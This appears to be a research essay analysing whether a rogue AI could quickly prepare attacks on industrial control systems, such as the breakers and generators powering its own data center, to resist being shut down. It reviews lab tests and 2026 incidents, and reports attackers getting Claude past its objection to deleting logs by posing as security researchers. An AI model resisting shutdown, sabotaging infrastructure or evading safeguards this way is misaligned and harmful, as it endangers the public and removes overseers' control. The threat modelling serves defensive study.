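The six-minute figure comes from research for Vellox Striker, a Booz Allen product that imitates AI attackers. The product is part of a security range that the company markets as a way "to fight AI with AI", in the words of Help Net Security's *Booz Allen's Vellox brings AI vs. AI defense to protect critical infrastructure* (2026). In *Cyber-Physical Defense Operations*, the company also advertises the Chantilly laboratory alongside its security services for industrial clients. Results showing that AI outpaces human defenders help Booz Allen sell these products.

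The results may still be correct, but Booz Allen chose both the objectives and the environment, and a company that does this can easily end up with eight objectives that its models can meet. Eurasia Review rightly calls for independent replication, which is difficult while the models are unnamed.

Frenos and Forescout are security companies too, so they have a similar interest in alarming results. Forescout's report is more credible because it admits, against the company's interest, that its expert might have done better without AI. Anthropic's account of the water plant presents its own product as useful to defenders, but PNNL, a public laboratory, confirms the three hours. AISI has no product to sell, and its result is the most modest of the successful attacks on a whole network, with seven failures in ten attempts against a network that nobody was defending.

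### Defenders and undiscovered flaws

AISI says it can't be sure that Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system, and it plans new ranges with active monitoring and people or software that respond to an intruder. Some evidence already suggests that defenders can slow an AI down. Booz Allen plants false clues in a network to lure AI attackers away from real systems, and says that coordinated measures of this kind cut the attackers' success by more than 95 percent in its own tests, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen*. The company reported this result while launching a product based on such clues, so the number calls for the same caution as the six-minute figure.

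Test networks may also be easy because the testers put the weaknesses there. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) concludes that a leading model can carry out a complete intrusion into a real network by itself. But The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reports that, in the same research, nearly every model found a flaw the testers had planted, while all nine leading models scored zero on a real, previously unseen flaw in a large, widely used program. Old industrial equipment has plenty of known flaws, so an attacker may not need to find a new one. A site that had fixed its known flaws would be a much harder target than most test networks.

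Second-hand evidence from defended systems points the other way, though none of it concerns industrial equipment. Medairy and Turner quote Senator Mark Warner, who cited a briefing from the head of the National Security Agency and said that Mythos had broken into almost all of the government's classified systems within hours during an authorized exercise. A US official was more careful, telling the Associated Press that the model had identified weaknesses within hours and noting that finding a weakness is different from using it.

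Many real plants are not well defended. Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption* (2026) reports a 2026 SANS survey in which only 18 percent of respondents were very confident that their industrial security tools could detect and respond to an attack that used AI. Another 55 percent were somewhat confident and described their coverage as partial. An undefended test range is a poor model of a large AI company's data center, but it may be a fair model of a small waterworks, which a rogue AI could threaten instead.

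### Processes the models had to understand

A model can show that it controls a robotic arm by moving it, without knowing what the factory makes. But the valve attack at Natanz depended on detailed knowledge of the enrichment process. To keep a data center running against its owner's wishes, an AI would similarly need to know which breakers feed which halls, how the transfer switches behave and what starts the generators.

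Some analysts think industrial plants are protected mainly by attackers' lack of this sort of knowledge. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) reports a warning from the security company Kaspersky that industrial firms are putting their engineering problems to public AI models, and that attackers will eventually benefit from the knowledge building up there. General engineering knowledge would help an AI understand a type of pump or relay, but not how an electrician wired a particular switch room, which is the sort of detail that makes an attack specific to one plant.

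A simpler attack needs less of this. To stop the utility's remote commands from reaching a breaker, an AI might need only the skills that the models showed in Booz Allen's laboratory: finding devices, identifying them and taking over the software that talks to them. Those skills are much closer to what this attack requires than to what Stuxnet required.

### Staying hidden, and making the effect last

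AISI's models were not penalized for setting off alarms, and Booz Allen's did not have to go unnoticed in a network for months. The repeated crashes in Forescout's test would have been easy to notice in a working plant. An intruder that finishes in 16 minutes has less need for secrecy, because there is little time to catch it. But a rogue AI that kept a finished attack in reserve would have to stay hidden, and the five tests provide no evidence on whether it could.

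In these tests, an attack also counts as a success as soon as it achieves its goal. In the real attacks, people such as the Ukrainian crews and the staff of the smaller Polish heat plant then started to undo the damage. A rogue AI would have to resist people like these for longer than they needed to find a breaker it didn't control.

A laboratory could directly measure how many minutes an AI's resistance would add to the disconnection time (E). The test would need a copy of a data center's power system, with a utility breaker, switchgear, generators and batteries. An AI would be instructed to keep the servers running while a crew tried to shut them down. The crew would be allowed to pull cables and work the breakers by hand.

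## Field reports of AI-assisted and low-effort attacks

The best-documented attempt outside the laboratory to reach industrial equipment with an AI model's help took place at a Mexican water utility in January 2026, and it failed. Other attackers caused damage that year, but they attacked badly protected sites and, as far as anyone has reported, did not use AI.

### The water utility in Monterrey

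Between December 2025 and mid-February 2026, a small group of hackers broke into nine Mexican government agencies and took about 195 million identity and tax records, according to Gambit Security's findings, reported in Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government and private citizen records*. The hackers used two commercial AI models, Claude and GPT-4.1, for much of the technical work. Gambit recovered their files in late February and asked Dragos to help with those from a water and drainage utility serving the Monterrey area. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* draws on more than 350 of these files, most of them malicious scripts that AI had written.

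The attackers got into the utility's office network in January and told Claude to gather information about it. They had not asked about industrial equipment, and Dragos saw no sign that they knew much about such equipment. Claude found a gateway, a server that passes data between the control systems and the office and lets staff monitor and control equipment through a web page. Claude identified the server, rated it a valuable target and noted that a single password protected it. Dragos reports that this happened within hours of the break-in.

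Claude then read the manufacturer's documentation, compiled lists of default and victim-specific passwords, and tried large numbers of them automatically. None worked, and Dragos found no evidence that the attackers reached the control systems.

Accounts differ on how much of this was Claude's own initiative. Dragos describes Claude as going on to attack the gateway, whereas Help Net Security reports that the attackers told it to attack once they had learned what the gateway was. In both accounts, Claude found the gateway unprompted. The speed of the search matters more for the timing argument than who thought of it, because a rogue AI that wanted to keep its power on would be looking for such equipment from the start.

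Claude worked impressively fast, but its speed is poorly measured. It wrote a 17,000-line program for use inside the network and kept revising it as parts failed. It also turned a basic program for controlling infected machines into a finished one within two days. Dragos estimates that Claude did days or weeks of such work in hours, but had no human team to compare it with. All the time saved was in the office intrusion, the first of Assante and Lee's two stages, and the attack never reached the second.

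The attackers also had to persuade Claude to help, a step that a rogue AI would not need. SC Media reports that Claude objected to requests to delete logs, and that the attackers got around this by claiming to be authorized security researchers. The campaign seems to have continued after it was publicized, since Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, connects it with activity in June 2026 that again involved several AI models.

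WaterISAC, through which American water utilities share security warnings, describes AI-enabled attacks as "not yet autonomous or highly sophisticated" in its notice *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk*. But it expects utilities to have less time between a break-in and a possible physical effect.

### The August warning about Siemens controllers

On 19 August 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA published *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*. This family of controllers includes some safety controllers and the models Stuxnet attacked at Natanz.

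The agencies say they have seen unnamed attackers use internet scanning services to find Siemens controllers in the United States that are open to the internet or poorly separated from other networks. They say they have also seen the attackers get in through default or weak passwords and use scripts written with AI, disguised as ordinary monitoring tools, to read and change data in the controllers' memory.

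The agencies assess that the attackers are "likely" exploring targets and developing their methods in order to disrupt infrastructure later. They say equipment damage and safety incidents could follow, but name no victim and report no outage. A university summary, *U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs* from the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, describes the activity as mostly reconnaissance and testing "rather than confirmed destructive attacks". TechRadar's headline, *Hackers are using “evolved” capabilities in AI-generated malware to hit US critical infrastructure*, overstates the evidence.

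The agencies don't say what the attackers changed in the controllers' memory. They suggest that the attackers may have been exploring, testing their tools or pre-positioning, so the changes may have been harmless test values, or they may have been designed to cause trouble months later.

On preparation time (P), the agencies claim that AI is "dramatically reducing" the expertise and time needed to write working attack scripts. They give no figure and don't explain how they know that AI wrote the scripts they describe. Siemens said the warning contains no new vulnerabilities, according to TechCentral.ie, so AI seems to have helped the attackers exploit weaknesses that owners could already have fixed. Benny Czarny, who runs the security company OPSWAT, told Infosecurity Magazine that the lesson is more to stop giving attackers a path to critical systems than to get better at detecting AI.

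The disguise could lengthen notice time (N). The agencies advise owners to look for changes outside maintenance hours and for traffic too regular to come from a person, but a small waterworks may have nobody to check.

### Attacks on exposed equipment in 2026

The United States and Iran went to war in February 2026. By March, attackers whom US agencies link to Iran were accessing industrial controllers at American water, energy and government sites. The agencies (FBI, CISA, NSA, EPA, DOE and CNMF) warned owners on 7 April in *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026).

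The attackers simply ran Rockwell Automation's own configuration software on rented servers and connected to the company's controllers that were open to the internet, according to Kaspersky ICS CERT's *APT and financial attacks on industrial organizations in Q2 2026* (2026), a quarterly review of published attacks. They copied the files that define what a controller does and altered the data on operators' screens. The World Economic Forum's *Cyberattacks target US infrastructure* (2026) reports that in several cases this disrupted operations and cost the owners money.

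If the war prompted the campaign, the attackers needed only weeks to prepare it. But they may have had a head start. Slowik's *Implications of Recent CISA Disclosures on Iranian OT System Targeting* (2026) identifies them as CyberAv3ngers, a group tied to Iran's Revolutionary Guards. MITRE's *Unitronics Defacement Campaign* (2024) records that the same group defaced the screens of another make of controller around the world in November 2023, apparently wherever it found one open. Slowik reports that by July 2026 the group had extended its campaign to Siemens and Schneider controllers and was uploading files designed to override safety functions.

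Also in July, attackers struck the operational technology of 30 community water systems in Minnesota. TechRadar mentions signs of Iranian involvement, but gives no preparation time and doesn't connect this attack with AI.

In March, staff at a water plant in Minot, North Dakota, found ransomware on the plant's SCADA system (Kaspersky ICS CERT, *A brief overview of the main incidents in industrial cybersecurity. Q2 2026*, 2026). Operators ran the plant by hand for about 16 hours until they had a replacement server. The city says the water stayed safe throughout.

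The British case got the most attention but has the thinnest sourcing. On 22 August the Telegraph reported that hackers linked to Iran had shut down a power plant for four days in July. The UK energy department called the plant a "small-scale energy generator" and said the wider system was never at risk, according to The Irish Times' *Iran-linked hackers accused of cyberattack that shut down British power plant* (2026). SecurityWeek's *Iran-Linked Hackers Shut Down UK Power Plant for Four Days* notes that almost everything else known about the case comes from the Telegraph's report. An expert quoted by Security Magazine said the attackers reportedly got in through a badly secured controller, which might have run something secondary such as a water tank. Losing the water supply could still stop the plant. The attackers may not have controlled the plant for all four days, because repairs or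 caution could explain most of that time.

The most destructive case took place in May at an Israeli food plant. According to Cooling Post's *Cyber attacker targets refrigeration plant*, the plant called in refrigeration engineers because its cold rooms were warming up. The engineers found that someone had reprogrammed the controllers and changed the login so that staff couldn't undo it. On the older of the plant's two cooling systems, the attacker had changed only settings and alarm limits, and the engineers restored it the same night. On the newer one, the attacker had erased the whole configuration and fixed valves open, which destroyed three compressors, and repairs took days. The security company Profero, which responded to the attack, blames a group directed by the Iranian state. Neither Cooling Post nor Kaspersky's review gives a preparation time or mentions AI in this attack.

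| Case (2026) | Preparation time | Use of AI | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monterrey water utility, January | Hours to find the gateway; the attack then failed | Shown by the attackers' own files | None on control systems, as far as Dragos could tell |
| Rockwell controllers in the US, from March | Possibly weeks | Not reported | False readings, some disruption and financial loss |
| Minot water plant, March | Unknown | Not reported | 16 hours of manual operation |
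| Israeli food plant, May | Unknown | Not reported | Three compressors destroyed |
| Minnesota water systems, July | Unknown | Not reported | Unclear |
| British power plant, July | Unknown | Not reported | Offline for four days |
| Siemens controllers in the US, reported in August | Unknown | Stated by US agencies, without published evidence | Data changed; no known damage |

### Any exposed site, or one particular breaker

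The premise that attacks take months or years to prepare is almost certainly false as a rule for all industrial attacks. It is hard to see why anyone would need months to log in to a controller that is open to the internet and has no proper password. The table is weaker evidence against the premise than the headlines are, though, because most of the start dates are missing. The smaller Polish heat plant, with its documented 11 days, is still the better counterexample.

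But the attackers in these campaigns mostly attacked whatever systems they found unprotected, which is much quicker than attacking a chosen target. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one controller in a thousand is unprotected and that checking one takes a minute. An attacker who will accept any victim finds one in about 17 hours on average. An attacker who needs one particular controller has a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting in right away, and otherwise must break into a protected site, which is slow. A rogue AI trying to stop a utility from cutting its power is the second kind of attacker, because it needs to control the specific breakers that feed its own data center.

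Most probes of exposed devices also stop short of an attack. Between September and November 2025, the company Cato Networks saw more than 235,000 automated requests to read data from industrial devices at 14,426 internet addresses, according to Help Net Security. All the attempts to change data came from one machine.

Attackers tended to fail when they met a working defense. At Monterrey, a decent password was enough to stop them. In Sweden, hackers tried to disrupt a thermal power plant in the spring of 2025, and the civil defense minister said the plant's built-in protection stopped them. Some of the remedies are simple. For example, US agencies advise owners of Rockwell controllers to turn a physical switch on the device to "run", which prevents anyone from reprogramming it over the network.

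The attackers who succeeded usually made something stop, and industrial systems are often built to stop when anything looks wrong. In April 2026 a student in Taiwan used radio equipment, some of it bought online, to send an alarm signal that triggered the emergency brakes on four high-speed trains and halted them for 48 minutes. A rogue AI would instead have to keep electricity flowing while a crew tried to cut it off. The attack on the Israeli food plant comes closest to this, because the attacker locked staff out of the controls while the damage was under way. But the engineers there were trying to repair a refrigeration system, which is much harder than switching one off.

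These attacks are more relevant to a rogue AI that tries to delay a shutdown with threats, because it could use any exposed site as a target. The Minnesota case suggests that it could attack dozens of sites at once. According to SecurityWeek, Phil Tonkin of Dragos said of the British case that such attacks are "often very repeatable" and that attackers could carry them out at scale. It is less clear how frightening such a threat would be, since Minot's operators kept the water running by hand.

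### How much the attackers understood

Kaspersky writes that many attempts to interfere with industrial systems in the second quarter of 2026 "appear either timid, lazy, or clumsy". Its main example is ZionSiphon, malware aimed at Israeli water treatment and desalination plants. The malware checks whether it is in Israel before attacking, but an error in that check makes it delete itself instead. The parts meant to communicate with industrial equipment are also unfinished.

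By contrast, the reviewers say the attacker at the food plant knew a lot about how industrial refrigeration works and how it can fail. They also discuss fast16, malware from 2005 that researchers identified only in 2026. It secretly altered the results of engineering software that simulated nuclear explosions, and its developers must have known a lot about weapons physics.

Help Net Security concludes that knowledge of the machinery is "the scarce ingredient" in such attacks. Kaspersky's review doesn't use that phrase, but it is a fair reading of the review. The reviewers expect AI to make up for much of the missing knowledge soon, and Help Net Security sees this beginning at Monterrey, where Claude explained the gateway to people who hadn't known it was there.

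The Monterrey case is limited evidence of what Claude can do. Claude recognized a commercial product with published documentation, but it never got past the login page, so nobody learned whether it could have worked out how the city's pumps and valves fit together.

The repairs at the food plant suggest how hard that knowledge is to get. To rebuild the erased configuration, the engineers had to trace every wire in the electrical panel against the drawings, which took days even though they were on site and had the owner's help. The sabotage required less knowledge of the site, because the attacker could erase the configuration without learning all of it. Keeping a particular breaker closed would require an amount of knowledge somewhere in between, because the AI would at least have to find out which controller to wreck.

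### Who reports these attacks, and what they miss

Investigators know about Claude's role at Monterrey because Gambit obtained the attackers' files. In most cases, nobody has comparable evidence. A controller doesn't record whether a person or a model wrote an ordinary command, so "not reported" in the table doesn't mean the attackers worked without AI.

Many attacks become public late or not at all. Poland's security agency disclosed only in May 2026 that intruders had broken into waterworks in five towns the year before and in some cases changed how equipment ran. A newspaper revealed the British attack a month afterwards. Kaspersky's list of 163 incidents for the second quarter includes only those confirmed by victims, so it omits attacks that victims kept quiet about or never noticed. Failed attempts probably go unreported more often than successful ones, which would make attackers look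 more capable than they are.

Security companies write most of the detailed accounts, and they have products to sell. Dragos, for example, has described the Monterrey attack in two ways. On the download page for its full report, *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications*, Dragos states that the attackers had no meaningful knowledge of industrial systems and that "The AI provided it". In its longer article, it warns against hype and says that current models offer no new industrial capabilities. The article is more believable because it plays down a threat that Dragos earns money from. Dragos also counts 11 government organizations among the victims on the download page, while Gambit counts nine. SC Media notes that Mexico's tax authority and electoral institute have dismissed the reported breach altogether.

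In nearly all these cases, the evidence of who was responsible is weak. US officials suspect Iran of breaking into fuel-tank gauges at American gas stations, but say they may never be sure because the hackers left so little evidence. Rob Lee of Dragos said of the British attack, "It's probably Iran. But probably isn't enough in geopolitics." He was worried about other countries posing as Iran. If a rogue AI had broken into an American waterworks that summer, the attack might have been blamed on Iran without the AI trying to imitate anyone.

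## Which stages of preparation AI could shorten

An attack on an industrial system takes months to prepare partly because people have to read manuals, write code and correct their mistakes. AI models did this kind of work quickly in the laboratory tests. But attackers also have to wait, perhaps for test equipment to arrive or for an employee to open a malicious email, and working faster would not shorten those waits. How much AI could reduce preparation time (P) therefore depends on how much of that time is labor. The experts who have analyzed the question mostly considered human attackers.

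### A forecast from 2020

*Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning* (Cary and Cebul, 2020), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examines how AI would change attacks that cause physical damage. It came out two years before ChatGPT and considers a model trained on one plant's data, not a chatbot that reads manuals and writes code.

Cary and Cebul thought much of the difficulty lay in "process comprehension", a nearly complete understanding of how the target works. Some attackers had spent as long as seven months inside a target before striking. Cary and Cebul thought machine learning could shorten this, and cited an experiment on a small water treatment system built for research. The experimenters trained a model using only data from the historian, the database where a plant stores its sensor readings and commands. A second program then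 tried random combinations of settings on the model and found 27 ways to make a tank overflow. Attacks found this way also worked on the real equipment, although it lacked the mechanical safeguards that might protect a working plant.

Cary and Cebul concluded that attackers using AI would still have to collect as much information as before, but would spend less time piecing it together. They expected this to help only states that could already attack industrial systems. Someone would still have to steal the data, write code for obscure equipment and put that code in the right place on the network.

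The expectation that AI would speed up development has largely come true, judging by the water plant attack that PNNL's agent rebuilt in three hours. The expectation that only experts would benefit looks doubtful. At Monterrey, Claude found the gateway and wrote the tools for hackers who showed little knowledge of industrial equipment. But those hackers never got in, and no published case shows AI helping a novice carry out planned physical sabotage.

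Another of their predictions, that attackers would use AI to fake sensor readings, remains unconfirmed. In 2017 researchers trained a model to send a controller false readings that stayed just below the level that would trigger an alarm. It worked on a test water plant and a test gas pipeline. None of the real attacks reported since then is known to have used such a model.

### Attacks on hundreds of targets

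*Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, by the AI policy research organization GovAI, examines a far larger attack, one that causes $100 billion in damage. GovAI estimates that around 100 million people would have to lose power for roughly a week, which is about 10,000 times more disruptive than any grid cyberattack on record.

A rough comparison with the 2015 attack in Ukraine supports this. If 225,000 customers each lost power for six hours, the outage totaled 1.35 million customer-hours. GovAI's scenario totals about 17 billion person-hours, or 12,000 times as much. The ratio would be lower if each customer were a household of several people.

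GovAI analyzes two ways to cause such a blackout. Attackers could physically damage critical grid equipment, or trigger a cascading blackout and sustain it. In a cascade, each disconnection leads to more, as could have happened in Texas in 2021.

*Electric Grid Cyberattack*, a tentative analysis on the forum LessWrong, explains why it is difficult to destroy grid equipment or to make a cascading blackout last. Large transformers and generators can take months to replace, but attackers would have to get past the equipment that protects them. A US government test wrecked a generator in 2007, but only after the testers had switched off its protection. Operators can usually reverse a cascading blackout within 24 hours. To make it last longer, attackers might have to frighten operators into leaving equipment disconnected.

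GovAI found no single technical bottleneck in either approach. The main constraint seems to be coordinating many different skills in attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets. The most capable states may already be able to do this, but the prospect of retaliation or escalation deters them outside wartime. An AI that could give less skilled attackers the same ability would probably pose more serious risks in other fields.

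For these reasons, GovAI considers the $100 billion attack a poor trigger for costly precautions against it. A $10 billion attack appears "qualitatively easier" and may be a more useful threshold. If damage rose in proportion to disruption, a $10 billion attack would still have to cut power to ten million people for a week, about a thousand times the disruption in Ukraine.

### From hundreds of targets to a few

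An AI trying to keep one data center running would avoid most of the coordination problem. It would need to control the utility's breakers for that site, the switchgear and the backup power, which might be only a few systems. Human attackers may also prefer to hit few targets. Kevin Mandia, founder of the security company Mandiant, says in Axios' *The Big One* (2026) that he expects a major attack to hit a few specific targets, because using the best weapons on everything makes no sense.

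A short list doesn't make each target easier, however, because the AI can't exchange a well-defended substation for a weaker one.

The list also grows if the AI runs in several places. If it ran in ten data centers and people could cut the power to each at five points, it would have 50 targets, which is within GovAI's range of dozens to hundreds. The AI could choose to defend only one data center, but if people knew all its sites, they could shut down the other nine and concentrate on that one.

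GovAI distinguishes between triggering a blackout and sustaining it. That distinction matters here too, because an AI in a running data center only has to sustain something. The fear of retaliation that restrains governments is unlikely to restrain an AI that expects to be shut down anyway.

An AI that relied on threats would face something closer to GovAI's original problem, because it would need to be able to do widespread damage. The US government estimated that the NotPetya cyberattack, which Russian military intelligence released in 2017, cost more than $10 billion. But NotPetya spread by itself and wiped data on ordinary computers, without the site-by-site work that a long blackout would require.

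### Labor and waiting in each stage

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses nine models of different cyberattacks to estimate which steps of an attack AI helps most. Nine human experts supplied estimates for one of the models, and language models simulating experts supplied the rest. AI appeared to help most with getting into the system, running malicious code and causing the final damage, and less with the other eleven steps, which include reconnaissance.

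Murray and colleagues estimated changes in risk rather than days saved, and they advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers. The judgments below rest mainly on the attacks and tests described in earlier sections.

Gaining **access** is mostly labor if the site has a weakness to find, as Booz Allen's test factory did. At a site with no obvious weakness, the attacker may have to wait for someone to discover a new flaw, for a contractor to make a mistake, or for a person to carry in an infected file, as with Stuxnet's valve version.

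*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls for AI, argues that skilled labor has been the main limit on the number of attacks and that AI is removing that limit. That may well be true of attacks in general, but more attacks don't mean that attackers will breach any particular well-guarded site sooner.

**Studying the process** is labor that an AI could shorten once the attacker has the data. But the AI can only study what the site has recorded, and most records show normal operation. If the site tests its generators once a month, the AI might wait a month to see how they start, and if the staff have never practiced a complete shutdown, the records won't include one. Exploring the system can also expose the intruder. Cary and Cebul mention a report that a version of the Havex malware was caught in 2014 after it accidentally caused an emergency shutdown.

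**Building** is the stage AI could shorten most, because programmers need little from the outside world. At 20 times human speed, the six months that Symantec guessed for Stuxnet's 2009 version would shrink to about nine days. An AI could also start from existing malware, as the makers of Industroyer2 did.

**Testing** requires controllers that someone has to buy and connect, so an AI would have to pay or trick people into doing it. Physical processes also limit how fast tests can run. A battery designed to last five minutes takes five minutes to run down, however fast the AI can analyze the result. An AI could skip the tests, but Triton shows the risk of using code that hasn't been tested enough.

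**Waiting for an opportunity** is often political for human attackers. Mandiant's investigators suspected that Sandworm timed its October 2022 attack on Ukraine's grid to coincide with missile strikes, though Small Wars Journal (2026) states this as fact. According to CSIS's *Iran Conflict Heightens Cyber Threats to U.S. Energy Infrastructure*, the US military reportedly cut power in Venezuela in January 2026 to support the raid that captured Nicolás Maduro.

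A rogue AI would have no reason to wait for a war. It might finish preparing its attack and then wait until people tried to shut it down, but P does not include time spent holding a finished attack in reserve. The same applies to human attacks. At the smaller Polish heat plant, the attackers may have spent their last four days waiting for the date of the other attacks, in which case they were ready after seven days, not 11.

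Secrecy adds delay at every stage. An AI in a hurry could save that time, but defenders would probably notice it sooner.

### The 270-day attack with faster labor

The invented attack from the discussion of the timing argument took 270 days to prepare. Suppose, again only for illustration, that 200 of those days are labor and 70 are waiting that the AI cannot hurry. If *L* is the labor, *s* is how many times faster the AI works, and *W* is the waiting, then

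P = *L* / *s* + *W*

An AI that does the labor 20 times faster finishes it in 10 days and is ready after 80.

| Speed of labor | Labor (days) | Waiting (days) | Preparation time (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 200 | 70 | 270 |
| 5 times faster | 40 | 70 | 110 |
| 20 times faster | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| 100 times faster | 2 | 70 | 72 |

Going from 20 to 100 times faster saves only eight more days. Computer scientists call this pattern Amdahl's law, which describes how the part of a program that can't run in parallel limits the speed of the whole.

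To beat the defenders in the original example, the AI would have to be ready in under 10 days. At 20 times human speed, the labor alone would take 10 days. At 100 times human speed, the labor would take two days, so the AI would have to cut the waiting from 70 days to less than eight.

If defenders were slower, taking 100 days to notice and one to act, they would stop the 270-day attack but not the 80-day one. If they took more than 300 days to notice, as the utility in Littleton did, they would stop neither. With these numbers, faster labor changes the outcome only when defenders take between 80 and 270 days to notice and respond.

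How much AI could shorten preparation depends on how the time divides between labor and waiting, which nobody has measured for a real attack. With 260 days of labor and 10 of waiting, the same twentyfold speed-up in labor would cut P from 270 days to 23.

### Many agents at once

An AI company can run many copies of a model at the same time. Extra copies speed up any work that can be split into separate parts, such as reading documents. They could also shorten the wait for access to the site by trying several routes in and using whichever opens first.

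Suppose each route takes 70 days to open on average, with the same chance of opening every day. With ten independent routes, the first opens after seven days on average. Adding 10 days of labor brings the total to 17 days instead of 80, which would still be slightly too slow to beat the defenders in the original example.

However, ten routes to the same site are unlikely to be fully independent, because they may all pass through one firewall or depend on the same maintenance shutdown. More activity also gives defenders more to notice, as when OpenAI's agents overloaded a server in July. Cary and Cebul doubted that a large number of programs could coordinate an attack inside a plant, because machines that normally have no reason to communicate would start sending each other messages.

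Outside the plant, coordination between agents is improving quickly. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) predicted that AI programs could "coordinate assaults across multiple targets simultaneously", which would ease the constraint that GovAI identified. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2026 was more cautious. According to TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*, the report said AI could help with several steps of an attack but could not reliably carry out a whole operation.

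Hundreds of agents have since joined the Hugging Face attack without anyone directing them, which weakens that conclusion for ordinary computer networks. But the agents attacked a single company, and none of them had to coordinate work on industrial equipment at different sites.

### Simulations and stolen documents

If an AI could test its attack in a simulation, it would need much less equipment, and testing would mostly take labor. The 27 attacks on the water tank show that testing in simulation can work for a simple process with good records.

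The grid is harder to simulate. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University report that many studies of threats to the grid rely on synthetic or outdated models of the network. Different ways of simulating basic operations, such as how operators call on reserve power, often give conflicting results. An AI could test its attack in hundreds of different simulations and keep only a version that worked in all of them. That would guard against some errors, but not against a safeguard missing from every simulation.

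An AI could shorten the study of the site by using stolen documents. The makers of CrashOverride, the malware used in Ukraine in 2016, relied partly on information from their attack the year before. Companies often keep engineering drawings on the office network, and an AI could read thousands of pages in hours. If a developer had used the AI to help design or run its data centers, the AI might already have their drawings.

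Drawings show what engineers planned, which may differ from what electricians installed. An AI can't follow a cable by hand, but it could find some of the differences by comparing the drawings with live sensor readings. Owners can make this harder by restricting access to the drawings and readings. Cary and Cebul recommended protecting the data historian in particular.

### Defenders with AI

Defenders can use AI too. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a channel for infrastructure operators, the US government and AI companies to fix flaws before attackers exploit them, S&P Global reports. The order also called on federal agencies to help local utilities and other small organizations get AI security tools. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that small and medium-sized organizations, which run much of the critical infrastructure, have the most to gain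 because they lack expertise and money.

Defensive work also involves both labor and waiting. An AI may find a flaw in minutes, but the plant might wait weeks for an outage before it can install the fix. Noticing an intruder involves less waiting, because much of the work is reading logs and comparing alerts. Hugging Face's investigators used AI to do in hours what usually takes days. If AI cut the notice time (N) in the example from 100 days to 20, defenders who take one day to respond would again stop the 80-day attack.

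Shorter preparation also gives defenders fewer chances to notice it. In 2020 Cary and Cebul proposed a federal team that would search industrial networks for intruders during the long time they spend on reconnaissance. A team that searched each site every 90 days would have three chances to catch the 270-day attack but might miss the 80-day one.

Attackers can also exploit weaknesses in AI defenses. Cary and Cebul describe experiments in which false sensor data hid an attack from a machine-learning detection system. In other experiments, researchers set off repeated false alarms, which in a real plant would probably lead staff to ignore the system or make it less sensitive. The US Department of Energy has built a testbed, Mjölnir, to measure how easily attackers can manipulate the AI models used in energy systems.

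Replacing staff with AI could also make an attack easier. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* describes human operators as a "non-digital barrier" between attackers and their effects. If a data center used AI to run its switchgear and no longer employed anyone who could open the breakers by hand, a rogue AI would face one less obstacle.
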